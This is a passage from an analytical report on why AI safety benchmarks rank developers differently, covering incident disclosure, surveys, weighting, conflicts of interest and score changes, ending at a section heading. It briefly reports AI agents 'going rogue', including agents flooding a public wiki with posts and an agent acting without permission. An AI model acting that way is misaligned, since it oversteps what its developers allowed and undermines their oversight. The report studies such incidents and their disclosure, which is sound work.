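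A reader who counted published incidents would find 19 for OpenAI and none for a developer that published nothing. The publicity can be unflattering too, as in the title of Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. But the number of published incidents depends on how many happen, how many the developer detects and how many it chooses to report:

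| Invented example | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 100 |
| Incidents detected | 19 | 20 |
| Incidents published | 19 | 2 |

Developer D had five times as many incidents as developer C but appears almost ten times as safe. Better monitoring can therefore make a developer look worse. OpenAI says it now monitors all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it might find more cases even if its models behave better.

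A developer may also be silent because it doesn't know what has happened. The four cases OpenAI added in mid-October all dated from June, but Forlini reports that the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. If it had reported everything it knew in July, those three would still have been missing.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index could both reward and penalise a company for the same disclosure. One indicator, under information sharing, covers the reporting of serious incidents. Another, under current harms, covers the incidents themselves and the company's response. The Summer 2026 edition closed before OpenAI set up its disclosure page, so any effect on OpenAI's grades would come later.

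It makes sense to judge reporting separately from harm. Reporting an intrusion honestly doesn't undo it, but graders would discourage honest reporting if they counted incidents without considering how hard each developer had looked for them. Graders can also give credit for a good response, as reviewers did for Alibaba Cloud when they judged that it had properly addressed an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

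### Asking companies directly

A survey can reduce uncertainty about what a company does, since the company may answer a question about something it never thought to publish. Google DeepMind and Meta gave such answers about whistleblowing in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which also covered internal deployment and safety teams. A survey can also provide evidence that a company lacks a safeguard, such as Z.ai's reply that it had commissioned no outside testing.

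But companies can ignore a survey as easily as they can leave a document unpublished. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also reported five participants, out of eight companies, for the previous edition. The number stayed at five because at least one company joined when xAI dropped out.

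The five companies that answered in 2026 took the top five places in the overall ranking, although Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Their answers may have revealed controls that raised their grades, or companies with better controls may have been more willing to answer. Answering also counts in a company's favour because participation is itself an indicator. The ranking alone can't show how much each of these mattered.

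A missing reply does not prove bad practice. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments how they had kept them, and all but Inflection replied. Yet Inflection was one of only two companies that later received credit for empowering their trust and safety teams.

Surveys are least useful for learning about controls that companies keep secret for security reasons. The Future of Life Institute publishes the answers to its survey in full, so a company that wouldn't describe its defences on its own website has little reason to describe them there.

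### Evidence from journalists, whistleblowers and outside researchers

Journalists and whistleblowers don't need a company's cooperation, and they can supply evidence that a safeguard is missing, which official documents usually lack. An employee might reveal, for example, that a promised safety test never took place. But people rarely risk their jobs to report that a company's security is better than it has disclosed, so these sources are more useful for correcting undeserved credit than for finding undisclosed good practice. Such evidence is also scarcer at companies that discourage staff from speaking.

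Outside researchers can sometimes find an incident from the traces it leaves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

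The day after outsiders published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework, which it released later that month. The outsiders were able to expose the company's silence and help prompt the new disclosure policy only because the agents had written to a public website. A control that operates entirely inside a company, such as restricted access to model weights, leaves no such public evidence.

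## Why do benchmarks rank the same developers differently?

Meta ranks above Google DeepMind in one of the five main benchmarks and below it in the other four. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's safety framework 21 per cent and Google DeepMind's 20. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21 per cent and Meta 5 in July 2025 (20 and 5 in the version Stelling and colleagues cite), and the Future of Life Institute's panel gave them 2.01 and 1.32 a year later. Google scored 77 per cent and Meta 67 in the White House study, and Google also ranked higher in the Transparency Index.

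The table compares the order of five leading developers. This reference worked out the positions from the published scores, leaving out every other company.

| Benchmark | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's assessment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
| AI Safety Index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| AI Lab Watch | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
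| Transparency Index | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
| White House study | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | (xAI did not sign) |

The benchmarks agree on much of this order. Anthropic ranks first or second in all of them, xAI ranks last wherever it appears, and most of the differences are among the developers in between. Some of the agreement may come from shared evidence, since the Institute uses material from both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

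Two benchmarks can rank the same developers differently because they differ in scope, measurement or weight. Scope is the set of subjects a benchmark covers. Measurement is the evidence and standard used to assess each subject. Weight is each subject's share of the total score.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Benchmarks rank developers differently partly because they assess different things. In AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 56 per cent for publishing safety research and helping outside researchers, while Meta scored 28 per cent. By this reference's calculation, that category accounts for about a quarter of the gap between their overall scores. SaferAI gives no credit for such work because it assesses only safety frameworks.

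The Safety Index also covers many things that SaferAI leaves out, and Google DeepMind's lead is largest on some of them. The last column uses the Institute's numerical values for the letter grades.

| Safety Index domain | Google DeepMind | Meta | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B- | D+ | 1.4 |
| Current harms | C | D- | 1.3 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D | F | 1.0 |
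| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ | 0.4 |
| Safety frameworks | C | C- | 0.3 |

The gap is smallest on safety frameworks, the only subject that SaferAI scores. On that subject, both benchmarks find the two companies close together.

Benchmarks also measure different things, and a company can lead on its plans for assessing risk but trail on the assessments themselves. Nearly half of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in AI Lab Watch comes from risk assessment, on which it scored 29 per cent and Meta scored 1 per cent. Stein-Perlman looked at whether companies tested their models for dangerous capabilities, or ran experiments to see how much the models helped people cause harm, while Stelling and colleagues looked at what companies had promised in writing. They gave Meta 41 per cent for risk modelling, the highest mark of the twelve companies, because its framework describes how a model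 could lead to a disaster.

One could also call this a difference of scope, if one treats promises and actions as separate subjects. Any exact split between the causes therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines a subject.

The Safety Index's domain on frameworks is a clearer case of measurement. The Institute took the domain's four indicators from SaferAI, yet its reviewers put Google DeepMind slightly ahead. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and they had newer evidence, including Meta's April 2026 framework. Without the reviewers' individual marks, outsiders can't separate the effect of the newer evidence from that of the reviewers' judgement.

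Assessments based on policy documents don't always favour Meta, either. In the 2023 review of the policies that companies wrote for the UK government, Google DeepMind scored 75 per cent and Meta 48 per cent, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Google DeepMind scored higher even though it had not published a policy on what it would do as its models became more dangerous, which is the main subject of today's frameworks.

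Google DeepMind would rank above Meta in both AI Lab Watch and the Safety Index however their categories were weighted, because it scored higher in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories and all six of the Index's domains. If AI Lab Watch weighted its categories equally, for example, Google DeepMind would still lead by 20.1 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

In SaferAI's assessment, by contrast, the ranking depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Meta scored 15 per cent for risk governance and Google DeepMind 12 per cent. The table shows this reference's calculation of the results with risk governance left out and the other three dimensions weighted equally.

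| Developer | All four dimensions | Without risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32.7% |
| G42 | 24% | 19.7% |
| Meta | 21% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23.3% |

Meta and Google DeepMind tie, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, and G42 falls from third place to fifth. The tie is based on rounded scores, so the unrounded scores could differ by up to one point. Keeping governance but raising the share of risk treatment from a quarter to a third would put Google DeepMind very slightly ahead.

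Changing a single mark could also reverse the order. One of SaferAI's criteria counts for 5 per cent of the total, so raising a company's mark on it from 25 to 50 per cent adds 1.25 points, which is more than Meta's lead. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable assessors could disagree about such a mark.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the different rankings to their benchmark's focus on explicit commitments. Meta made more of these about risk modelling and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". They regard the benchmarks as complementary because each measures a different aspect of safety. Their explanation accounts well for the disappearance of Google DeepMind's large lead on other benchmarks. Meta's one-point lead in their results is too small to need an explanation and is better treated as a tie.

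### Research on ratings of environmental and social conduct

Investors met the same problem earlier with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that the correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

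To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They then estimated how much each category contributed to each agency's overall rating, which let them divide the differences between agencies into three parts:

| Cause | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
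| Scope | One agency considers lobbying, another doesn't | 38% |
| Weight | Both consider lobbying, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a rater effect. An agency that thought well of a company overall tended to give it better marks in individual categories, even when those categories were largely unrelated.

The three causes also apply to AI benchmarks, but the ESG study's percentages don't. The study could estimate them because the agencies had rated hundreds of the same companies. Only four companies appear in all five AI benchmarks, far too few for such an estimate. Scope probably matters more in AI because ESG agencies all try to rate roughly the same thing, whereas SaferAI says it scores promises and Wan and colleagues say they score disclosure.

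The small share of disagreement attributed to weights is consistent with two of the three scores in the worked case, since no reweighting would put Meta ahead in AI Lab Watch or the Safety Index. But in SaferAI's assessment, the companies' scores are so close that a small change in weights reverses their order. Weights may therefore explain little of the disagreement between benchmarks in general and still decide where a particular company ranks.

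A rater effect is possible in AI benchmarks too. Anthropic leads five of the Safety Index's six domains. It may have better practices in general, or a reviewer who admires its research may also read its governance documents more generously. One test would be whether reviewers who graded a company higher than their colleagues did in one domain also did so in others. Outsiders can't run that test because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

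### Does one standard fit every developer?

Benchmarks may also rank developers differently because a standard suits some kinds of business better than others. In Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index, AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 68 out of 100. The seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged less than half of that, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged about eight points lower than those seven.

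Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information than consumers do. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takon some of the model's risks, so it may want to know where the training data came from, while someone planning a holiday with a chatbot has little use for that information. The pattern has exceptions, such as Amazon, which scored only 39. One company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business focused on enterprise customers, but the three highest scorers are all such businesses.

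Other indicators disadvantage consumer companies. The Safety Index includes serious incidents, and plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that the companies' chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. A developer that sells only to businesses has fewer chances to cause this kind of harm directly. A clean record may therefore reflect who a company's customers are as much as how careful it is, though the indicator is still fair because the harm is real.

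Comparing open models, whose weights anybody can download, with closed ones raises similar problems. The five open developers in the Transparency Index scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, mainly because they disclosed more about data and computing power. But the open developers' scores varied widely, from 95 for IBM and 66 for AI21 Labs to an average of about 30 for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. A company can publish the weights people need to run a model without disclosing how it made the model.

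Developers that publish their models' weights are at a disadvantage on some indicators in the Safety Index and AI Lab Watch. The Index scores whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which these developers have little control over. AI Lab Watch scores how well a company prevents misuse of its models through its own online service, but those protections don't restrain people who have downloaded the weights.

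A low mark is reasonable here, because the danger follows from the company's own decision to publish. The White House pledge on weight protection covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta's zero for it concerns models that Meta hasn't yet released or chooses to keep private. A low mark for failing to protect published weights would make less sense, since nobody needs to steal them.

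The same pledge also applied to different models depending on when a company signed. Wang and colleagues report that the July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any then on the market. By September, the White House had changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company with a weak model could therefore take on duties for its next model, even if the new one was far behind the frontier.

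Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for each company or for each role in the supply chain. The White House did something similar in 2024, when its commitments against sexual abuse through AI-generated images gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Separate duties would make each score more meaningful but leave fewer questions on which to compare all the companies.

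### Chinese developers and state rules

Chinese developers work under binding rules on matters that American companies have often handled through voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute writes that its ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than leadership by the companies. Reviewers criticised the companies for leaving extreme risks to the government, and one reviewer called this "complete passivity".

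Whether a company deserves credit for a protection the law requires depends on what the grade is for. The legal requirement matters to readers who want to know how the company would behave without it, but not to users who only want to know whether the protection exists. The Institute's letter grades combine these two purposes. The same problem now arises with American companies, because California requires large developers to publish the safety frameworks that once earned them credit for acting voluntarily.

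Public documents may also be a poor guide to how Chinese companies manage risk. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their indicators may reflect American or Western assumptions, partly because the whole team works in the United States. For example, Chinese companies may submit to government oversight in other ways. To reduce the problem, a Chinese-speaking team member searched further for information about Alibaba and DeepSeek. One of the Safety Index's seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing.

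A company's home country is a poor predictor of its score in the Transparency Index. Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29, compared with 36.5 for the American companies other than IBM, but the two lowest scores belonged to American companies, xAI and Midjourney. Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same mark on 88 of the 100 indicators, which could reflect a shared legal environment, but xAI and Midjourney also matched each other on 88.

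### Full marks for questions that don't apply

In the White House study, 14 of the 16 companies earned full marks for watermarking, although only eight made models that produced images or audio. Wang and colleagues automatically gave the other eight full marks. Of the eight that made such models, Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met all four indicators, Stability AI missed the one on audio, and Apple missed all four.

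The reasoning is that a company can't break a promise about products it doesn't make. That makes sense for judging whether companies kept their word, but less sense for ranking them, because the automatic marks count the same as marks for actual work. By this reference's calculation, the automatic marks make up 32 of the 256 marks that the 16 companies received.

Automatic marks for questions that don't apply also change the order of the companies. Adobe and Inflection both scored 37 per cent, with 11 marks out of 30. Adobe earned its four watermarking marks, whereas Inflection received them automatically. Counting only the questions that apply would leave Adobe at 37 per cent and reduce Inflection to 7 marks out of 26, or 27 per cent. Anthropic's lead over Google would shrink from more than three points to 0.3.

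Leaving out such questions also has a drawback, because companies would then be scored on different sets of questions. If the remaining questions were harder than the ones left out, a company could score lower because it has a narrower range of products. The best solution is probably to mark these questions "not applicable" and publish the total both with and without them. Wang and colleagues do something similar for watermarking by reporting a separate average for the eight companies that make images or audio.

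The Transparency Index has a milder version of the problem. A company that lacks a figure can usually earn the mark by naming who has it. This is fair to companies such as IBM and Writer, which often can't see how business customers use their models, but it means that a developer that publishes a figure can earn the same mark as one that explains why it can't.

### Do the assessors have a stake in the results?

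The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for agreeing with it on one policy matter, by endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the Institute organised. Companies also get credit for answering the Institute's survey and for having leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A company whose chief executive believes these risks are exaggerated would lose the credit for acknowledging them, however well it manages other dangers.

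Answering the survey probably has little effect on the grades. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, each could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta was far larger, at 0.69 points, and both companies answered the survey. But Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, were only 0.01 points apart, so the survey indicator alone could have decided which of them came fifth.

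The Institute's main safeguard is that outside experts give the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Some have public positions on AI policy. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for regulation, and David Krueger initiated a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These positions give them no financial reason to favour one company, but may affect which practices they consider important. The Institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. Its own staff also choose the indicators and assemble the evidence, and the outside panel can't fully correct for those choices.

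AI Lab Watch had fewer safeguards because one person, Stein-Perlman, ran it. He says that he worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe and that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls". He gave 21 per cent of the total to preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers, a danger that someone with other concerns might weight much less. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers if he doubted them, he replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute.

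SaferAI has a more direct connection to a company it scored, since it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Even if the scoring wasn't lenient, this help could have raised G42's rank, because people who know what SaferAI looks for can help a company write a document that contains it. G42's framework may well be better as a result. Its third place shows that the framework matches SaferAI's idea of good risk management. But it is weaker evidence about G42's practice than the same rank would be for a company that wrote its framework without SaferAI's help.

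Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish their reasons, so a sceptical reader can compare G42's marks with those other companies received for similar wording. Having someone outside SaferAI score G42 would be a stronger safeguard.

Klyman, a member of the Transparency Index team, moved to Google in October 2025. The team finalised the scores before he moved and had Bommasani review his contributions, and Wan and colleagues state that he took no further part in the project. These precautions are reasonable, but his start date doesn't show when he began considering the job, and the team was discussing draft scores with companies, including Google, in August and September. Google's published score of 41 shows no obvious sign of favour, as it is almost exactly the average for the 13 companies.

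Bommasani was himself one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Wan and colleagues report that companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that didn't, counting xAI, which signed only part of it, as a signatory. They disclose his role beside that comparison. They don't attribute the difference to the code, because the EU published it midway through their work.

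## When a score changes, has the developer changed?

A developer's score can rise or fall between two editions of a benchmark even if the developer changes nothing. The Transparency Index is the best case to study because it has appeared three times. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

A score can change for four reasons. Companies may have changed their practices, which is the only one of the four that can make anyone safer. They may instead be disclosing more or less about the same practices. The researchers may have changed the indicators, or scored a different set of companies.

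The table gives each company's score in every edition that included it. Some of the earlier scores are calculated here from the changes that Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Wrote its own 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Yes |
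| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | No |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | No |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | No |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | No |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was the only company to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) all rank in the middle, with an average score of 38. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. The five companies disclosed less than the others about data and computing power, and slightly more about what happens after release.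 Many of the post-release indicators reward written policies, which large companies have the staff to produce.

### How much of the fall comes from a different set of companies?

In 2024 the researchers scored only the 14 companies that agreed to write a report. In 2025 only seven agreed, but the researchers also scored six others because of their importance. Nine companies appear in both editions. We calculated the averages for each group for this report.

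| Group | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 54–55 | 49 |
| The five scored only in 2024 | About 63 | – |
| The four scored only in 2025 | – | 21.5 |

The nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of 5.2 to 6.1 points, about a third of the headline fall of 17. This is a range because Stanford CRFM reports only that AI21 Labs dropped by less than ten points. The rest of the fall comes from replacing five companies that had scored well with four that scored badly. The average among companies willing to write a report fell only slightly, from 58 in 2024 to 54 in 2025, but far fewer companies volunteered, which is itself a loss of transparency.

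The average for the nine companies doesn't show how much their changes differed. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The other four each lost less than ten points.

The average score of the six companies in all three editions rose from 36 in 2023 to about 53, then fell to 43 in 2025. The order of the six nearly reversed over that period, with Meta and OpenAI falling from the top two places to the bottom two.

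### What do the new indicators prevent anyone from concluding?

Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, so it must have lost at least 20 of them on new or altered indicators. Readers can't tell from its total whether Meta disclosed less or faced a harder test. The same doubt applies to improvements, since IBM gained 31 points, at least 22 of them on new or altered indicators.

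A company that resubmitted its 2024 report word for word would probably have scored lower, because it had no reason at the time to cover subjects that were added later, such as synthetic training data. But some of the altered questions were easier, so nobody knows how much harder the test became overall. The researchers could find out by scoring one year's reports against both sets of indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns readers about the changed criteria in its text but not in its title.

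Comparing answers to the same question in both years avoids this problem. Wan and colleagues give these examples of companies disclosing less:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | No figure |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | No supplier named |
| Meta | It trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
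| Amazon | It would tell customers about new versions and give them time to switch | No public policy on versions, though each model has a labelled stage in its life cycle |
| Mistral | Its flagship model had open weights | Its flagship model has closed weights |

Only Mistral's entry clearly records a change in what a company did, and even that depends on which model counts as its flagship. The other entries show a change in disclosure. AI21 Labs also stopped reporting the computing power, energy and carbon emissions from training its model, yet it had the third-highest score in 2025, so a high total can hide less disclosure on particular subjects.

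In 2024, OpenAI described how human reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned offenders. The system card for its 2025 flagship, o3, contained much less about enforcement, mentioning for example that the model could refuse to generate an image that might break the rules. This difference does not show that OpenAI stopped enforcing its policies. The information had probably moved to a different document, since the Future of Life Institute credits the company with publishing regular reports on how it disrupts malicious use.

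Other changes affected whole documents. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

### Does writing a report raise a company's score?

The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Some of this gap could be due to who wrote the report, because a company can include information that outsiders cannot find. On 59 per cent of the indicators covering data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a mark.

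To check whether these companies were already more open, Wan and colleagues used six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as open weights or published terms of use. Writing a report can't raise these scores much, because the researchers could find the evidence themselves. The companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 out of six, compared with 3.5 for the others. This gap is 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index. Six fairly easy indicators can't show exactly how much of the overall gap existed before the reports, but they suggest that a good part of it did.

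The results for individual companies are also inconclusive. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and lost only five points, perhaps because it worked closely with the researchers after they sent it a draft score. Mistral also stopped writing its own report and lost 37 points. Meta wrote its own report in both years and still lost 29 points.

By this reference's calculation, the average score of the seven companies that wrote reports in both years fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, but without IBM the average fell by 6 to 7. The researchers could test this better by compiling a second report on each of these companies from public sources and scoring both versions. The difference would show how much each company gained by writing its own.

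### Did xAI fall because it stopped answering the survey?

The AI Safety Index is easier to compare over time. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two. xAI's score fell by almost half between these editions, and the company also stopped answering the Institute's survey. The table compares xAI with the other companies in both editions.

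| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 2025 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 2026 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
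| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |

At first sight, survey participation seems to explain much of the change in scores. xAI's score fell when it stopped answering the survey, while Meta, which started answering, was the only company whose score rose. xAI's grade dropped from C to D for information sharing, which takes account of survey participation, and from D to F for governance, the subject of many of the survey questions.

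But DeepSeek answered neither survey and fell slightly further than xAI. Its information-sharing grade also dropped by a full letter, from C- to D-, and its governance grade from D to F. Z.ai answered both surveys, and its governance grade still fell from D to F. So something else must have lowered at least some of these grades, and it may have lowered xAI's too.

A score may have changed because of the reviewers. Two of the eight people on the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 panel left, and one new member joined. Since not every reviewer grades every domain, replacing one could noticeably change a domain's average. The reviewers may also have become stricter or responded to real events. For example, they criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of children.

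The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, may also have changed some scores. Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D- even though its overall score rose. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. The new indicator on incidents covers this kind of evidence.

OpenAI's letter grade dropped from C+ to C although its score fell by only 0.03 points.

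### What changed in SaferAI's ratings?

Between its 2024 and 2025 ratings, SaferAI stopped counting public documents other than safety frameworks. A company with a vague framework but a lot of published safety research could therefore lose marks without changing either. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both publish a lot of research, scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024.

MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) records that Meta's score rose from 14 to 22 per cent over the same period. Meta had since published a safety framework, which gave the assessors something new to score. The framework is a real change in Meta's written commitments, but the size of the rise is unreliable because the scoring rules changed too.

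Small differences between scores are even weaker evidence that a developer has changed. Anthropic's score was 35 per cent in July 2025 and 34 per cent in the later paper by Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic didn't replace its May 2025 framework until February 2026, so the difference probably comes from the assessors.

The White House study has had only one edition and can't show a trend.

### Do benchmarks change what developers do?

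Benchmarks have led some companies to disclose more. The best evidence is that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during the 2024 round of the Transparency Index. Every company that was scored in both 2023 and 2024 released some. The companies put this information in reports written for the index, so it is unlikely that they would all have published it at that time anyway. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for roughly half of their marks.

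Much of what the companies disclosed described things they were already doing. Several clarified, for example, that they didn't use human labour to create training data. Others revealed how much computing power they had used or how they enforced their usage policies. This is useful to outsiders, but a company can disclose how it bans users without changing which users it bans. Cooperation also fell in 2025, when far fewer companies agreed to write a report.

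Wan and colleagues also credit their index with prompting new disclosures about the protection of model weights. In 2025, eight of their 13 companies disclosed measures against theft, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of 16 companies disclosed nothing on the subject at the end of 2024. The two studies covered different sets of companies, though, and Wang and colleagues asked narrower questions. Still, the result shows that companies can say more about weight security than they used to. Anthropic and Google were both among the eight, although they cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

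In the Winter 2025 Safety Index, the Institute advised Meta to answer its survey and be more open about how it protects whistleblowers. By Summer 2026 Meta had done both. Anthropic promised in 2025 to publish its whistleblowing policy and later did. But US states were also passing laws on frontier AI, so these companies may have acted for other reasons.

The Institute had less success with harder requests. In both editions, it asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable. It also asked DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies, and neither had done so by June 2026. Companies seem to respond more readily when a recommendation requires little of them.

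Research on the older Ranking Digital Rights index suggests how a benchmark could add to the pressure on companies. *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2024) used a 2018 evaluation of that index to study whether such scores can help social movements. The evaluation included interviews with 14 civil society organisations (Ranking Digital Rights, *Using Data to Support Social Movements*, 2022). An index can give activists evidence that journalists regard as objective and that activists would find expensive to gather themselves. Activists with different aims can also use the same data to tell different stories. But many of the organisations didn't know how to use the tens of thousands of data points, and had few staff to work it out.

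Kogen's interviews concern how activists use scores, so they can't show that companies changed their conduct. The index's own results are mixed. Ranking Digital Rights (2019) reported that most of the 24 companies it evaluated had improved in at least one area, which is a weak standard because a company could have declined in others. In its first evaluation of the largest platforms in three years, Ranking Digital Rights (2025) found that companies were stagnating and in some cases becoming less transparent.

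Direct pressure based on the scores also had limited success. In October 2019, the campaign group Access Now wrote to all 24 companies, asking each to improve in one area. Ten had replied publicly by the time of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's report, according to that report, *Stepping up to the challenge*, but a company could reply without improving.

### Writing to suit the rubric

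The 2025 Transparency Index gave companies an example of a good answer to each question. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the examples' format.

IBM didn't necessarily game the index. Its answers contained details that most companies withheld, such as an estimate that its model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. A standard format also makes answers easier to compare. But a score of 95 leaves the index little room to record further improvement.

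Safety frameworks are easier to tailor to a benchmark because SaferAI gives marks for commitments before anyone has acted on them. A company with the median score could nearly triple it, to just below the peer ceiling of 54 per cent, by copying the best passages from other frameworks, which SaferAI quotes alongside its marks. The benchmark would have worked if the company then kept those commitments, but otherwise the score would have risen without any change in the company's safeguards.

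Changing the questions makes this harder, but it also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. A benchmark could keep a large core of fixed questions for measuring trends and change the rest in each edition. Nine fixed questions out of 100 are too few to measure trends, and they don't cover enough of the subject.

### What would show that safeguards had changed?

Showing that a safeguard has changed requires evidence of how it worked before and after, measured the same way. The examples in the table are invented.

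| Safeguard | Change in paperwork | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | A new page describes access controls | The number of staff who can copy the weights falls from 400 to 40, and access logs confirm it |
| Protection against misuse | The usage policy becomes longer and stricter | The same team, with the same time and tools, finds far fewer ways to get dangerous answers |
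| Whistleblowing | The company publishes its policy | Records show that people independent of the accused manager investigate reports faster |
| Control over releases | The framework gives a committee the power to object | A dated record shows that the committee delayed a release until staff had fixed a fault |

Even good evidence of change wouldn't prove that a benchmark had caused it. Researchers could check by comparing safeguards that the benchmark scores with similar ones that it doesn't. If a company improved both equally, a new law or a recent accident might be a better explanation. If it improved only the scored ones, the benchmark probably had an effect, though the company may have neglected other safeguards as a result.

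Assessors could also keep some questions secret until companies had submitted their evidence. If a company's score rose by 20 points on the published questions but stayed the same on secret ones about the same subjects, the company would probably have learned to answer the rubric without improving much else.

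## Would common reporting rules and audits make developers comparable?

Common rules would make developers comparable only if every developer answered the same questions, used the same scope and definitions, and let someone else check its answers. None of the schemes below meets all three requirements.

Two developers can give a regulator the same answer to the same question, and readers may still be unable to tell which takes more care. Suppose both say that a person reviews 90 per cent of the changes to their training code. One might count any change that an employee has opened, while the other counts only changes that an expert has tested. One might include every model it is training, and the other only its flagship. Either figure could also be wrong.

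### The Hiroshima framework

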